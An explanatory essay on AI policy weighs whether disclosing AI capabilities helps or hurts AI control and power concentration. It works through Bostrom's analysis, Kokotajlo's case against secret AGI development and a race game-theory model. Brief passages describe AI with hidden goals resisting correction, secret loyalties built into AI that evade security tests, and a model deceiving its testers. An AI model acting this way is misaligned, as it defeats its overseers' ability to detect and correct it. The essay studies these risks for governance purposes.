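# Does openness about AI capabilities help or hurt the control problem and the political problem?

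## What openness about AI capabilities means

Openness about AI capabilities means making known what AI systems can do now and what their developers expect next, without saying how to build them. A company that publishes its model's test scores but keeps its training methods secret is open in this sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether such openness is good for the world in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017; first circulated in 2016). He judged each kind of openness by its effect on the control problem and the political problem, both of which he tied to the creation of extremely advanced AI. His verdict on openness about capabilities was mixed.

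### The control problem and the political problem

The control problem, in Bostrom's words, is "how to design AI systems such that they do what their designers intend". The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the difficulty in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) with Google Maps. Plotting a route is a fairly simple job, and Google's engineers had spent years perfecting the program, but it still occasionally sent people over the edge of a cliff. Google patches the program when this happens. The worry about advanced AI is that a system could also act against its makers' intentions and be capable enough to stop them from patching it.

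The political problem is how to get the "individuals or institutions empowered by such AI" to use it "in ways that promote the common good". Suppose a government uses facial recognition and data mining to identify dissidents. The software does what its operators want, so control has not failed; the problem is what the operators use it for. Bostrom lists this case among his nearer-term concerns, together with the use of AI and robots to suppress protests. The political problem itself concerns far stronger systems, at human level or above, but they could be misused in the same way. Solving one problem does not solve the other, since a tyrant could still misuse an AI that obeys perfectly.

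### The debate after OpenAI's founding

Bostrom was writing about a question already in dispute. On 11 December 2015, a group of researchers and investors launched OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory whose funders had pledged $1 billion. OpenAI promised in *Introducing OpenAI* (2015) to encourage its researchers to publish their work, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and to share any patents with the world. Its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Altman expected the group's work to surpass human intelligence one day, and said that it would be open source and usable by everyone, not just by Google. This was an answer to the political problem, on the reasoning that no small group can dominate the rest if many people have powerful AI.

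Alexander replied six days after the launch. He thought OpenAI had skipped the control problem. A careful developer needs time to test a powerful system, and if that developer has already put the working design on the internet, someone less careful can download it and switch it on. He worried most about a hard takeoff, a jump from modest to superhuman ability too quick for anyone to adjust. He conceded that OpenAI's approach would make much more sense if progress were slow and control easy.

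Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the essay on 2 January 2016 and warned him that open-sourcing AI was no panacea. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails reprinted the correspondence in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), using exhibits from Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk the same day that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the company came closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that the company did not have to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI had already published that part of the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) to defend itself against Musk's claims.

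Others wanted more openness than OpenAI did. Bill Hibbard's *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) replied to Alexander in support of a petition for transparency about how AI works and what people use it for. Hibbard hoped to turn public opinion against large secret projects.

Nearly everyone in this exchange argued about code and research methods. Hardly anyone separately discussed whether a laboratory should tell people what its systems can do. Bostrom, who knew of no earlier academic work directly on openness in AI, distinguished between kinds of openness and treated openness about capabilities as a separate kind.

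### The kinds of openness

Bostrom describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which comes in degrees. (Even the most open laboratory of his day, he points out, could have gone further and installed webcams and microphones so that outsiders could listen in on its meetings.) He separates these kinds:

- **Source code:** the programs, which others can then run or change.
- **Science:** algorithms, and the ideas and insights that come out of research.
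- **Data:** the data sets that a developer uses.
- **Safety techniques:** methods for controlling AI, and what the developer knows about the risks.
- **Capabilities:** what AI can do at present, and how soon the developer expects more.
- **Goals:** what the organisation is trying to achieve, to which he later adds its plans and the way it governs itself.

Unless he specifies otherwise, Bostrom uses "openness" in the paper to mean openness about code and science only, so his general statements about openness are not claims about test scores.

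A developer can be open in one of these ways and closed in another. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, OpenAI was open about capabilities but closed about most of the science. GPT-4 is a large language model, a system that learns to predict the next piece of a text. The report covers its capabilities, limitations and safety properties, but gives only a few general details about how OpenAI made it: the broad type of neural network, the mixture of public and licensed training data, and a later stage of training on human feedback. OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing both competition and safety.

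When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code, so news of a new ability often came with an account of the method. Readers can no longer count on getting both. In June 2026, Anthropic published a long document on the abilities and risks of its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, but the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists the models' parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

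In *Clopen AI*, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) proposed a simpler division into technical information (papers, data, source code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, timelines, the membership of ethics boards). Information about capabilities can belong to either category. A forecast of what next year's model will do is strategic, while test results usually appear in technical papers.

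### What counts as capability information

Publishing test scores is the plainest form of openness about capabilities. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, includes a table comparing the model's results with previous records and human performance. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7%, above the previous record of 63.7% but below the human score of over 92%.

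A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Researchers can use the measure to track progress across models after older tests have become too easy.

Some information about capabilities is descriptive or only roughly quantified. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that it produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects but did poorly on highly technical ones. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that preceded Mythos 5, has a section called "Impressions", in which staff collected outputs that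 struck them as revealing or odd. Such reports are hard to compare, but they can reveal things that no test was designed to detect.

Developers can also disclose results from internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the date on the system card. The card includes results of an internal survey, examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's own researchers and engineers, and problems the company found in its safety processes after it began using the model. Outsiders have few other ways to learn about this period, when a developer may already rely on a system that nobody else can examine.

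The other half of Bostrom's definition is expected timelines, which are by far the least certain part. In its founding announcement, OpenAI said it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. A developer can also report the pace of progress without naming a date. Anthropic, for example, wrote that Mythos Preview's gains were above the trend of its earlier models, and attributed the difference to causes other than AI speeding up its own research.

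In practice, disclosing what a model can do often also reveals something about how to build it. In its 2019 announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that it expected performance to rise further with more computing power and data. This forecast also gave competitors a hint about what to try. The same announcement gave the model's size (1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network) and described it as a direct scale-up of its predecessor. Even a score published without other details can serve as an existence proof. It shows that something can be done, which helps others do it even if the method stays secret.

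### Publishing, demonstrating and releasing

Openness about AI capabilities can mean publishing a result, demonstrating a system, or releasing it. Publishing a result means stating what the system did, and the reader has to trust the statement. Demonstrating a system means letting outsiders watch it work or try it under conditions the developer sets. Releasing it means letting other people use it for their own purposes, either through a service the developer can switch off or by handing over the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which nobody can take back.

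OpenAI did each of these to a different degree with GPT-2. In February 2019 it published the full model's scores. It also showed samples of the model's text, which it acknowledged picking by hand but believed were fairly representative. It released only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. In May it released a somewhat larger version and shared the two largest with partners in AI and security who were working to prepare society for such models.

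The gap was wider with Mythos Preview. Anthropic decided against general release largely because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Selected organisations that maintain important software got access for cybersecurity work only, and outside testers, including government bodies, examined the model for several kinds of risk. Anthropic noted that this was the first time it had published a system card for a model without making the model generally available. Two months later, Anthropic offered its next model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, blocks tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks those blocks and is available to a small number of trusted partners.

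The distinction matters because most launches include published scores, a demonstration and a new product on the same day. If a rival then rushes out its own model, it may be reacting to the scores, to the demonstration, or to the prospect of losing customers to a better product. Only the first two reactions would be much evidence about the effects of capability information. Critics of openness have also blurred this distinction. The forum post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* contains the objection that OpenAI, "by sharing their results", makes it easier to create close competitors. The concern that follows is that outsiders will build on OpenAI's published research, which is a matter of openness about science.

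### Audiences, and the effects in dispute

Rivals read capability news to learn whether they are ahead or behind. Investors read it to make money. Bostrom remarks that whoever first knows that a market-moving technology has become feasible can trade on that knowledge. Governments want to know when they may have to act, and safety researchers want to know which dangers are close enough to work on now. The news also matters to the public because it bears on their jobs and how they vote.

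Targeted disclosure means giving information to chosen audiences, such as a regulator or an outside evaluator, and withholding it from the rest. Some disclosure laws now rely on it. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI said it planned to show technical details to third parties who could advise it on how much to make public. Bostrom expected people to disagree about who should receive information. He thought technocrats might fear that a broad public debate would produce "more heat than light", while believers in direct democracy would object to leaving such decisions to programmers, chief executives and officials. Targeted disclosure only works for information that stays private, because anything a company tells the public also reaches its competitors.

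Developers have private motives for publicity as well. It brings prestige, and it helps with hiring, because researchers like to build a reputation. Bostrom sets these motives aside, since he is asking what is good for the world and not what is good for a laboratory. Three effects of capability openness are in dispute:

- **Foresight:** outsiders who know what AI can do and what its developers expect may be able to prepare in time, and to put more work into the control problem where the danger is greatest.
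- **Racing:** competitors who learn where they stand may give up safety for speed, because being first matters to them (the race dynamic).
- **Expropriation:** a government that can see which project leads, and when it is about to succeed, may find it easier to take ownership or control of the project or its results without the owner's free consent, with nationalization as the complete form.

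## The strategic argument for and against

Bostrom's 2017 paper is mostly about openness in science and code. He discusses openness about capabilities only in a few scattered paragraphs and an endnote, so readers have to piece together his argument about foresight, racing and expropriation.

### Foresight

Bostrom writes that openness about capabilities would increase the "ability of outsiders to influence or adapt to AI developments". A bank that learns AI systems will soon be able to break into its software can adapt by replacing the software in time. A legislature that learns the same thing can influence AI development by requiring developers to test models for this ability before releasing them.

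He expects most of the benefit to come from many people each planning a little better. The one specific benefit he names concerns the control problem, where more accurate forecasts of the risks would lead to "more investment in solutions in states of the world where they are particularly needed". This is a narrower claim than saying that openness raises spending on safety everywhere. For example, a foundation might have $10 million for research on control and no idea whether dangerous systems are five or twenty-five years away, so it spends half now and saves half. If developers' published results convince it that the true figure is five years, it spends all $10 million now instead of $5 million. If they convince it that the figure is twenty-five, it can save more to spend later, when researchers better understand the systems they need to control.

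This works only if the published information is accurate, the foundation believes it, and five years is long enough to do the research. Accuracy is hard to ensure because a developer chooses what to test and what to report. If its best internal system is well ahead of anything it has described, a funder who trusts the public record will overestimate the time left, and may do worse than one who knew nothing and hedged.

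Bostrom thinks, as he says elsewhere in the paper, that developers can probably fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its capabilities, because they get more objective feedback about capabilities. So developers most need outside experts to correct their judgement of safety. This further limits the benefit, because those experts can learn from a test score how powerful a system is but very little about whether its developers can control it. They may learn that the system urgently needs a safety check without gaining any way to do one.

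Bostrom says it is "not immediately clear" how foresight would affect either the control problem or the political problem, and he does not claim that it reliably leads to good decisions. The argument for foresight assumes that people who can see further ahead tend to do better, and it is only as strong as one's confidence in the people and institutions that would receive the information.

### Does capability news tighten the race?

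Bostrom's worry about racing concerns a developer that is ahead and wants to be careful. Suppose its AI works, but a way to control it will take another six months to design, build and test. Nobody could have done this work earlier, because it depends on the details of the finished system. The leader can stop and do the work if its nearest rival is two years behind, but if the gap is only two months, stopping means giving up the lead to someone who may be less careful, and perhaps losing any influence over what happens next.

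A close race also makes it harder to accept safety measures that reduce performance. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept that for a while and use the time to find control methods that do not slow the system down, or to get enough international coordination to stop anyone from launching the faster, more dangerous version. In a close race, a developer that accepted the slowdown could lose its lead.

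The number of competitors matters as well as the gap between them. Bostrom expects that if enough teams are near the frontier, at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. For example, if each rival independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two rivals (1 − 0.9²) and about 65% with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The argument so far is about sharing science and code, which brings competitors closer together by evening out what they know. If everybody has the same algorithms, the main differences left are in computing power and data. Publishing test scores doesn't give competitors the algorithms, so it is far from obvious that openness about capabilities tightens a race at all, and Bostrom is more careful when he suggests it. In his abstract, he lists "source code, science, and possibly capability" as the kinds of openness that could tighten the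 competition. Later he writes that openness about capabilities risks worsening the race dynamic "in some models". His endnote cites one simple model, which he developed with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which teams that know more about one another's capabilities are on average less likely to solve the control problem, even if the information does not help them design anything.

Suppose the leader is nine months ahead, meaning that its nearest rival would need nine months at its present pace to reach the same point. The leader can pause for six months and still be three months ahead. If it publishes its methods and this saves the rival five months of work, the lead shrinks to four months, and the leader can no longer pause for six months without falling behind.

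If the leader publishes only its test scores, the rival saves no work directly, but it may respond by speeding up. At one and a half times its old pace, it would cover the nine months of work in six and erase the leader's margin. In this example, capability news rules out the pause only if it makes the rival at least 50% faster. In a closer race, a smaller speed-up would be enough. With a lead of seven months, it would be about 17%.

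News about capabilities can also change what the leader does, even if the rival's pace stays the same. A leader that is nine months ahead may be afraid to pause if it does not know the size of its lead. If its rivals publish their capabilities, it will learn that it has time to pause. But a leader may instead learn that it is only two months ahead, and rush. Whether the information helps on balance depends on how often each case occurs and how strongly the teams react.

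A published score might lead a rival to speed up by showing what is possible, since a team that knows a thing can be done will spend less time doubting its approach. A chief executive can also use news that a competitor is ahead to make a case to investors. Published scores also make it harder for a developer to accept a performance handicap for safety, because anyone can compare two systems' scores, but the care that went into the systems is much harder to see. Bostrom does not discuss this effect, but his slow, safe AI would look like a failure in a public ranking of speed.

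Still, these effects are weaker and less certain than those of a company giving away its methods. They depend on rivals having spare effort or money, or on the scores revealing something about how to build the system. If every competitor is already working as fast as it can and knows roughly what is possible, news about capabilities will change little.

### When a government takes over

A government that wants to control advanced AI has to know which project to take over and when. Openness about capabilities would help it see "exactly when and where it would need to intervene", as Bostrom puts it, and so might make nationalization more likely.

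Openness about capabilities could raise the chance of nationalization, while openness about science and code could lower it. If methods are public, developers in many countries can use them, and a government that takes over one company gets little that other developers lack. Bostrom adds that this kind of openness might encourage a culture among AI researchers that is more hostile to government or corporate control. On this reasoning, the most tempting target is a company that publishes its scores and hides its methods, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, because the government can tell that the company has something valuable that it can't get elsewhere.

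A point in Bostrom's own paper weakens the part of the asymmetry that concerns science and code. He writes that once everyone has the algorithms, computing power matters relatively more, and that it is "somewhat possible for governments to control". If hardware is the bottleneck, a state can still seize much of what matters by taking over data centres, even though it cannot take back published papers.

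Bostrom does not say whether nationalization would be good or bad, but he thinks the answer may depend on "who would control advanced AI if it is not nationalized". Information that made nationalization easier would help with the political problem if it let an elected government that answers to courts and a parliament take over a company whose founder answers to nobody. It would hurt if it let a dictatorship take over a laboratory that has bound itself to share the benefits of its work. People who want governments, elites and ordinary people to share control of advanced AI roughly in proportion to their existing power will also fear nationalization less than people who trust a particular laboratory more than the state.

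The same kind of comparison applies to the control problem. A state that took over the only leading project and had a long lead might have time for the six months of control work, but one that took over a project to beat another state would itself be in a close race.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a forum post about the move towards state-run AI projects, gives some reasons to be pessimistic about nationalization. One is that classified programmes are very hard to oversee, as with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, which came to light only through leaks. Another is that dictators have depended on workers to produce things, on enforcers who have families and moral limits, and on large numbers of trusted people to watch everyone else, and AI could do all of these jobs. A government that takes over a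 project will probably also classify the results, which would end the openness that helped it decide when to step in.

### Bostrom's verdict

On balance, Bostrom leans slightly towards openness about capabilities. For the political problem, he writes that one may "perhaps judge" the effects of many people gaining foresight to be "positive in expectation". For the control problem, he counts better planning and prioritisation as a benefit. He stresses that this benefit requires openness only about a project's plans and capabilities, so a developer could provide it without revealing technical details. He weighs these benefits against the danger of a worse race dynamic, which he takes from models.

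He never combines these arguments into a recommendation, and he is much more favorable to other kinds of openness. Openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" to him as long as it does not reveal too much else, and openness about goals is "generally welcome". Among the policy implications at the front of the paper, he endorses a partial openness that lets outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans and goals, but he does not list openness about capabilities.

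He calls the whole analysis "tentative and preliminary", and that description fits the part about capabilities better than most. He admits that he does not know whether a greater chance of government control would be good or bad, then immediately reaches a favourable judgement on the political problem without explaining which consideration decided it.

The answer also depends on whose welfare counts. Bostrom mostly judges by existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects, which matters most to somebody who gives future generations as much weight as people alive today. A close race is more attractive to somebody who cares mainly about people alive today. It makes the benefits of AI more likely to reach many people, and an individual gains far more from getting some share of an astronomical fortune than from getting a large share instead of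 a small one. On that view, even if news about capabilities does make the race closer, it does less harm than it would if judged by existential risk.

### The case against secret development

Bostrom mostly asked what outsiders would do with information about capabilities. Another question is what insiders would do if outsiders lacked that information. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that secrecy would make both loss of control and concentration of power more likely. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

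He guessed that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. The gap was only six weeks for Mythos Preview, counting from its first use by staff, but the capabilities must have existed in some form before that. He expects the delay to grow once a company can use its AI to automate its own research, which is when outsiders would most want to know. He thinks the company's leaders will stay quiet because they fear a public backlash and competitors who race harder to catch up. Privately, they may also fear that someone will shut them down. He compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off the money.

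This leaves a few dozen people to work out whether the most powerful AI in the world is safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide what to do about their findings. Kokotajlo's examples of these decisions include whether the AI should always be honest and whose side it should take if the company and the government disagree. Another example closely resembles Bostrom's slow, safe AI. Staff find a redesign that would probably let them monitor the system's high-level thoughts, but it would take a lot of time and money and make the system less powerful. Bostrom's developer is kept from choosing the safer option by pressure from rivals, whereas in Kokotajlo's example hardly anyone outside the group knows there was a choice, so few outsiders can object if the group talks itself out of the redesign.

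Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists worried that it would ignite the atmosphere, so they did the calculations, argued for a while and decided it was safe. Kokotajlo expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, with "fewer calculations and more speculation". He singles out failures that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. One of these could be enough for a catastrophe if the system is more capable than its makers. He thinks the most likely result of secret development is that a small group will run a superhuman system, wrongly believing that it has the goals its makers intended.

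If Kokotajlo is wrong about this and the small group solves the control problem in secret, it would have a system that obeys it and that nobody else can match. It could use the system to help take over the US government, or for something less dramatic. For example, Kokotajlo imagines leaders who fear going on trial for reckless decisions they made earlier and ask their AI how to avoid it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger in more detail. Someone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers, officials and other helpers, any of whom can refuse. The report describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty that security tests miss and that appears only after the military has deployed the system. Or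 a few insiders could keep for themselves the best AI for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Capability information is most relevant to the last case, since other people can hardly demand access to a system they have never heard of. It would do little to expose a secret loyalty, because finding one requires an audit of the system itself.

A coup of this kind could also worsen the control problem. The plotters would have to trust their AI with a great deal of power and could not easily have other people monitor it, which would make it easier for an AI with goals of its own to act on them.

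### What Kokotajlo wants published

Kokotajlo used to have a worry similar to Bostrom's. He thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, and that the best protection against misuse of AGI was for good people to build it first. He now thinks that rivals "will be racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless", and that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He also thinks that the Chinese government will find out anyway. Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, and security staff at the major AI companies have told Kokotajlo that Chinese intelligence has probably already penetrated the companies.

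His proposals go well beyond test scores:

- Chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret.
- Once its systems reached a set level on agreed tests, a company would publish its best internal results on every capability of interest.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to any model that the company was still using internally.
- The company would publish and keep updating a safety case, a document that explains to the public why it thinks it is not endangering them.
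- Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into the safety of the most advanced models. Nearly all of that gain would come from access and the safety case, not from the scores. Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, treats access as a priority in its own right and warns that the gap between what a laboratory's employees and outside researchers can use may widen. If a laboratory publishes an internal model's scores, outsiders learn that this gap exists but still can't use the model.

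Capability information matters more to the other half of Kokotajlo's argument, because a society that knows what is happening is harder to take by surprise. He expects openness to bring other people into the conversation but leave the decisions with the same small group. He says he is not confident in all this, and much of it is prediction about how executives and presidents would behave in a situation nobody has yet been in.

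### Would disclosure speed up rivals or help criminals?

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that American AI companies do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so even if the Chinese government learns everything anyway, an American competitor might not. The commenter expected Kokotajlo's measures to speed up other developers considerably by pointing them in the right research direction, helping them raise very large investments, and allowing distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation requires access to the model, so that concern applies to letting in ten thousand researchers but not to publishing scores. However, a company can learn something about research direction and investment from a well-chosen test result. The point about investment also weakens the claim that rivals are already going as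 fast as they can, because a company with more money can usually go faster.

Another commenter replied that companies have good private reasons not to publish voluntarily, but that a rule binding all of them might have different effects. The effect on safety would depend on whether companies spend more on it when their rivals are further behind, and how much that is worth compared with getting more people involved. The commenter also suspected that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is going on, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. If so, the public would learn a lot from disclosure and competitors very little, which is the best argument for openness about capabilities. This is only a guess, though, and it is more plausible for the general state of the field than for a single system that only a few dozen employees have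 seen.

The first commenter then raised further complications. Information should flow from reckless companies to careful ones, but the companies that spend heavily on protecting their secrets may also spend heavily on safety, so compulsory openness might hurt the careful ones most. More sharing could speed up the whole field, or slow it down by making investment in secret methods less profitable. The commenter also saw perhaps a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would reduce safety spending overall. The commenter thought none of these points was very strong, and was sympathetic to the idea that transparency would probably increase spending on safety.

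Someone else doubted that much would stay secret. Everyone knows which problems developers are working on, such as longer tasks, better memory and fewer false statements, so a company that is three to nine months ahead is presumably ahead on those. This weakens both Kokotajlo's fear of secrecy and the fear of disclosure, since rivals would learn little that they could not have guessed. They could not guess which company has succeeded, however, and a government looking for a project to take over would need to know that.

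Kokotajlo concedes that his measures would let "various bad actors find out about various things sooner", but he thinks companies and officials exaggerate this cost, because foreign adversaries would get most of the information by spying and hacking anyway. This argument applies less well to criminals, who have no intelligence services. The debate about misuse in the comments was mostly about access to models. The sceptic noted that AI companies do not share "helpful-only" models, versions that have not learned to refuse harmful requests, even with academics. When told that companies could monitor the researchers, the sceptic agreed that this might work well, especially if each researcher had a limited allowance and people checked about 0.1% of the transcripts. But nobody can monitor what people do with published information. If a developer announces that its model can find serious flaws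 in a popular operating system, criminals learn that there are such flaws to find.

### Who gains power from disclosure?

The most pessimistic commenter attacked the political half of Kokotajlo's case, arguing that whoever decides a superintelligent AI's goals before it exists will hold all the power afterwards. By default, that is the heads of the company. If they inform the President honestly, power moves to the President, either through an open takeover or something subtler that keeps up the appearance of democracy. If they inform the public and try to set up a democratic process, the government will notice and take control of it, or the process will work so badly that its results are close to random. The commenter saw no existing way to faithfully combine the wishes of all humanity, and preferred to stop work on superintelligence. This is an extreme version of Bostrom's worry about expropriation,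 since in this account nearly every kind of disclosure leads to a government takeover.

Kokotajlo's post partly answers this, because he expects the White House to be involved whether or not the public knows. If a company didn't tell the President about its project, a whistleblower might alarm him and lead him to shut it down. If the company has already told him and persuaded him that China must not get the technology, his first thought about the whistleblower will be "Traitor!" So the state can still influence a project that is kept secret from the public.

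In his expropriation argument, Bostrom writes of "a government" as if it were a single actor, but a president, a legislature and a court can learn of a project at different times and want different things from it. Public disclosure informs all of them, along with the voters and the press. It may well make an open, legal nationalization more likely, as Bostrom thought, but also make it harder for a president and a company to reach a quiet arrangement. Which effect matters more depends on whether the legislature, the courts and the voters would act on the information, and the pessimistic commenter plainly thought they would not.

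To avoid the dilemma, *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that states restrict access to their AI capabilities but publish their alignment methods, the techniques for making AI systems do what people intend. Suppose the United States finds a better way to detect deceptive answers from AI systems. If it classifies the technique, its adversaries will go on building less safe systems, and an accident in one of those could harm Americans too. Publishing it would make everyone safer while the United States kept its lead. According to the post, however, knowledge about alignment and capabilities overlaps, since training a model on human ratings, for instance, makes it both better behaved and more useful.

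Capabilities would be less private under this scheme than the title suggests. The post also proposes that developers publish the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and disclose alignment failures, which would tell outsiders a good deal about what the systems can do. For example, a report that a model deceived its testers would also show that the model is capable of deception.

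## Formal models of races with known and unknown capabilities

Bostrom's warning about racing drew on a short game theory paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). In it, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how much care rival teams would take if each wanted to build the first powerful AI, and whether knowing one another's capabilities would make them more or less careful. They conclude in the abstract that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other and about themselves. Their formulas support only part of this conclusion, and several later models suggest the opposite.

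### How the 2013 model works

Each team's capability is a number between zero and some maximum, with every value equally likely. The team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

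A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

The maximum capability determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If the maximum is 1, a team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in skill. If the maximum is 10, dropping all precautions makes up for only a tenth of the largest possible difference, so it seldom changes who wins.

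Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They do this for unknown information (no team knows any team's capability, including its own), private information (each team knows only its own) and public information (every team knows everyone's). Learning a rival's capability never helps a team build anything in this model, so the effects of openness about capabilities are separate from those of sharing science or code.

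### Two teams, worked through

Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability is 1 and enmity is 1.

With unknown information, the teams are in identical positions and choose the same safety level, so each wins half the time. Suppose both choose 0.5 and one of them considers cutting its safety to 0.49. The cut raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, and winning is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains about 0.005. But the cut also adds one percentage point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses about 0.005. The two effects cancel out, so neither team wants to move from 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

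With private information, a team chooses half its capability as its safety level. Suppose the rival follows this rule, so that its score is half its capability. A team with capability 0.8 that chooses safety *s* then wins with probability 2 × (0.8 − *s*), and its expected payoff is *s* times that probability. The payoff is highest at *s* = 0.4. When both teams follow the rule, the more capable team always wins. Its capability is 2/3 on average, because that is the average of the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The winner's average safety is therefore 1/3, and the risk is about 67%.

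With public information, only the gap between the teams' capabilities matters. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8 and its rival's is 0.5. If the leader chose safety 0.4, its score would be 0.4, and the rival could beat it by choosing any safety level below 0.1. At enmity 1 the rival would do so, because the leader's victory is worth nothing to it and even a small chance of its own success is better. The leader therefore chooses safety equal to the gap, 0.3, so that the rival cannot beat it even by dropping all precautions. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so the risk is again about 67%.

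In this example, a team that learns its own capability becomes more dangerous, but publishing every team's capability adds nothing to the average risk, although it changes the risk in particular races. If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, publication lowers the risk from 55% to 30%, because the leader learns that it has room to be careful. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, publication raises the risk from 55% to 90%.

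### Is public information worse than private?

The general rules are only a little more complicated. With *n* teams, maximum capability μ and enmity *e*, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(*en*) under unknown information. Under private information, a team with capability *x* chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Under public information, the leader chooses its gap over the second team divided by *e*. Safety never goes above 1 in any of these cases. For two teams, the rules give these risks of disaster:

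| Maximum capability | Enmity | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Public information can be as safe as private information, or safer. At enmity 1, the two are equally dangerous for any number of teams if the maximum capability is 1 or less. At any lower enmity, public information is safer if skill matters little enough. With two teams and enmity 0.5, private information is safer only when the maximum capability exceeds about 1.7.

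Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the paper, though not in the abstract. They suggest encouraging teams to share more when capability and enmity are both low, and to keep what they know secret when either is higher. They add in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which would make agreements harder to reach.

Enmity matters so much here because a rival that minds the leader's victory less is less tempted to undercut the leader on safety. At enmity 0.5, a leader with a gap of 0.3 can choose safety 0.6 instead of 0.3. With private information, the same fall in enmity helps less, because a weak team doesn't know whether its rival is even weaker and still takes large risks.

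The last row of the table shows the opposite case, where skill almost entirely decides who wins. With private information, the winner takes risks only if its capability is below 2 out of 10. This requires both teams to be below 2, which happens 4% of the time. With public information, the winner takes risks whenever its rival is within 1 point of it, which happens 19% of the time and includes cases where both teams are strong enough that they would have been careful with private information.

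More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risk in the worked example rises to 80% under unknown information and 83% under private or public information. The exception is private information at high capability, where adding teams reduces the risk because it becomes less likely that all of them are weak.

The model's result that ignorance is always safest has little bearing on whether developers should publish, because it depends on teams not knowing their own capabilities. A developer that keeps its test scores secret still knows them. Armstrong and colleagues defend the assumption on the ground that nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work, so a team could know its staff and budget without knowing how close it was. That was reasonable in 2013, and it may still be partly true of the final steps. But a disclosure rule can only move developers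 between private and public information, and neither is always safer in the model.

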